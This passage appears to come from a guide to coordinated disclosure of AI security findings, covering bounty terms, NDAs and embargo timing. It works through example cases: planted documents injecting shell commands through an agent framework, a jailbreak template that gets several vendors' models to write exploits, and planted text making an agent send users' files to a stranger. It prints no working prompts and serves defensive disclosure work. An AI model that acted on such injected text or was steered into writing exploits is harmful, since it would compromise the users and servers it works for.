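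It is less clear whether someone who jailbreaks a model has to tell the provider. Happe and Cito treat notifying the provider as part of coordinated disclosure. But the rule applies to vulnerabilities, and developers' bounty terms often distinguish jailbreaks from vulnerabilities. A conference could settle this by naming safeguard bypasses in its rule.

The conference rules can also conflict with an NDA. For example, a researcher might report a biology jailbreak through Anthropic's bounty so that the paper can state that the provider was informed. The bounty's terms then require the researcher to get Anthropic's permission before publishing the finding at all. Anyone planning a paper should get that permission in writing before joining the programme, or use the email address and give up the reward.

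### Three findings and where to send them

**Command injection in an agent framework.** Suppose a researcher finds that a popular framework sends model-written text to a shell, so an attacker can run commands on the server by planting a document. The defect is in the framework, so the researcher should report it privately to the maintainers. The model's supplier has nothing to fix. If the maintainers don't answer, CERT/CC can try to reach them.

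The researcher should withhold the exploit and the exact location of the flaw until there is a fix. An embargo of up to 90 days would be reasonable, which is the limit in the projects Stanley coordinates. It should be much shorter if attackers already know about the flaw. When Anthropic reports a flaw that attackers are exploiting, it aims for a patch or other protection within seven days, and may allow seven more if the maintainers are working on one.

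Once the maintainers release the fix, the advisory should name the affected versions and the weakness class, CWE-78. It should also explain that an attacker can reach the flaw through the model, since GitHub's records have no field for this. The researcher can withhold exploit code for a few more weeks while operators install the fix, because attackers copied the public code for React2Shell almost immediately. If the same mistake appears in several frameworks, the researcher should tell all their maintainers before publishing anything about any of them.

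Suppose one jailbreak template gets models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI to write working exploits, and also works on a model that people can download. The researcher should avoid signing an NDA with any of the four companies before contacting the others. Anthropic's cyber programme is a good place to start because its terms allow this. The researcher can report to SpaceXAI by email. OpenAI's and Google's public programmes exclude jailbreaks, so the researcher could send them the report through FLARE-AI and ask CERT/CC to help coordinate the response.

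If the jailbreak concerned biology instead, the two bounties together could pay up to $85,000. Before signing either company's NDA, the researcher would have to ask that company in writing for permission to tell the other. If either refuses, warning everyone affected matters more than the reward.

Researchers should keep the template and the harmful outputs private. Publishing the template would still help people attack the downloaded model, even after vendors have blocked it on the hosted ones. Researchers can publish a general account when the vendors have dealt with the problem, or after a fixed period such as 90 days if one of them never replies. Without a deadline, the slowest vendor could prevent publication indefinitely. The account can include the class of attack and overall success rates, but it should name a vulnerable model only after its developer has had time to respond.

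**A new example of a known class.** A third researcher finds that writing a request as a database query makes one hosted chat model write a scam letter. Fang and colleagues have already tested this kind of wrapper, but the researcher should still take a few minutes to email the provider the exact prompt, so that it can check its current filter. The researcher shouldn't expect a bounty.

Researchers have little reason to delay a general statement that the attack class still works on this model. Defenders can already prepare for it, and attackers learn only that one more target is vulnerable. Researchers should withhold the exact prompt until the provider has blocked it and close variants, and even then publish it only if testers need it for something a description can't provide.

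If a researcher finds that planted text can make an OpenAI agent send a user's files to a stranger, OpenAI accepts the report through its safety bounty as long as the attack works at least half the time. The researcher should wait for a fix before publishing details that would let others reproduce the attack.
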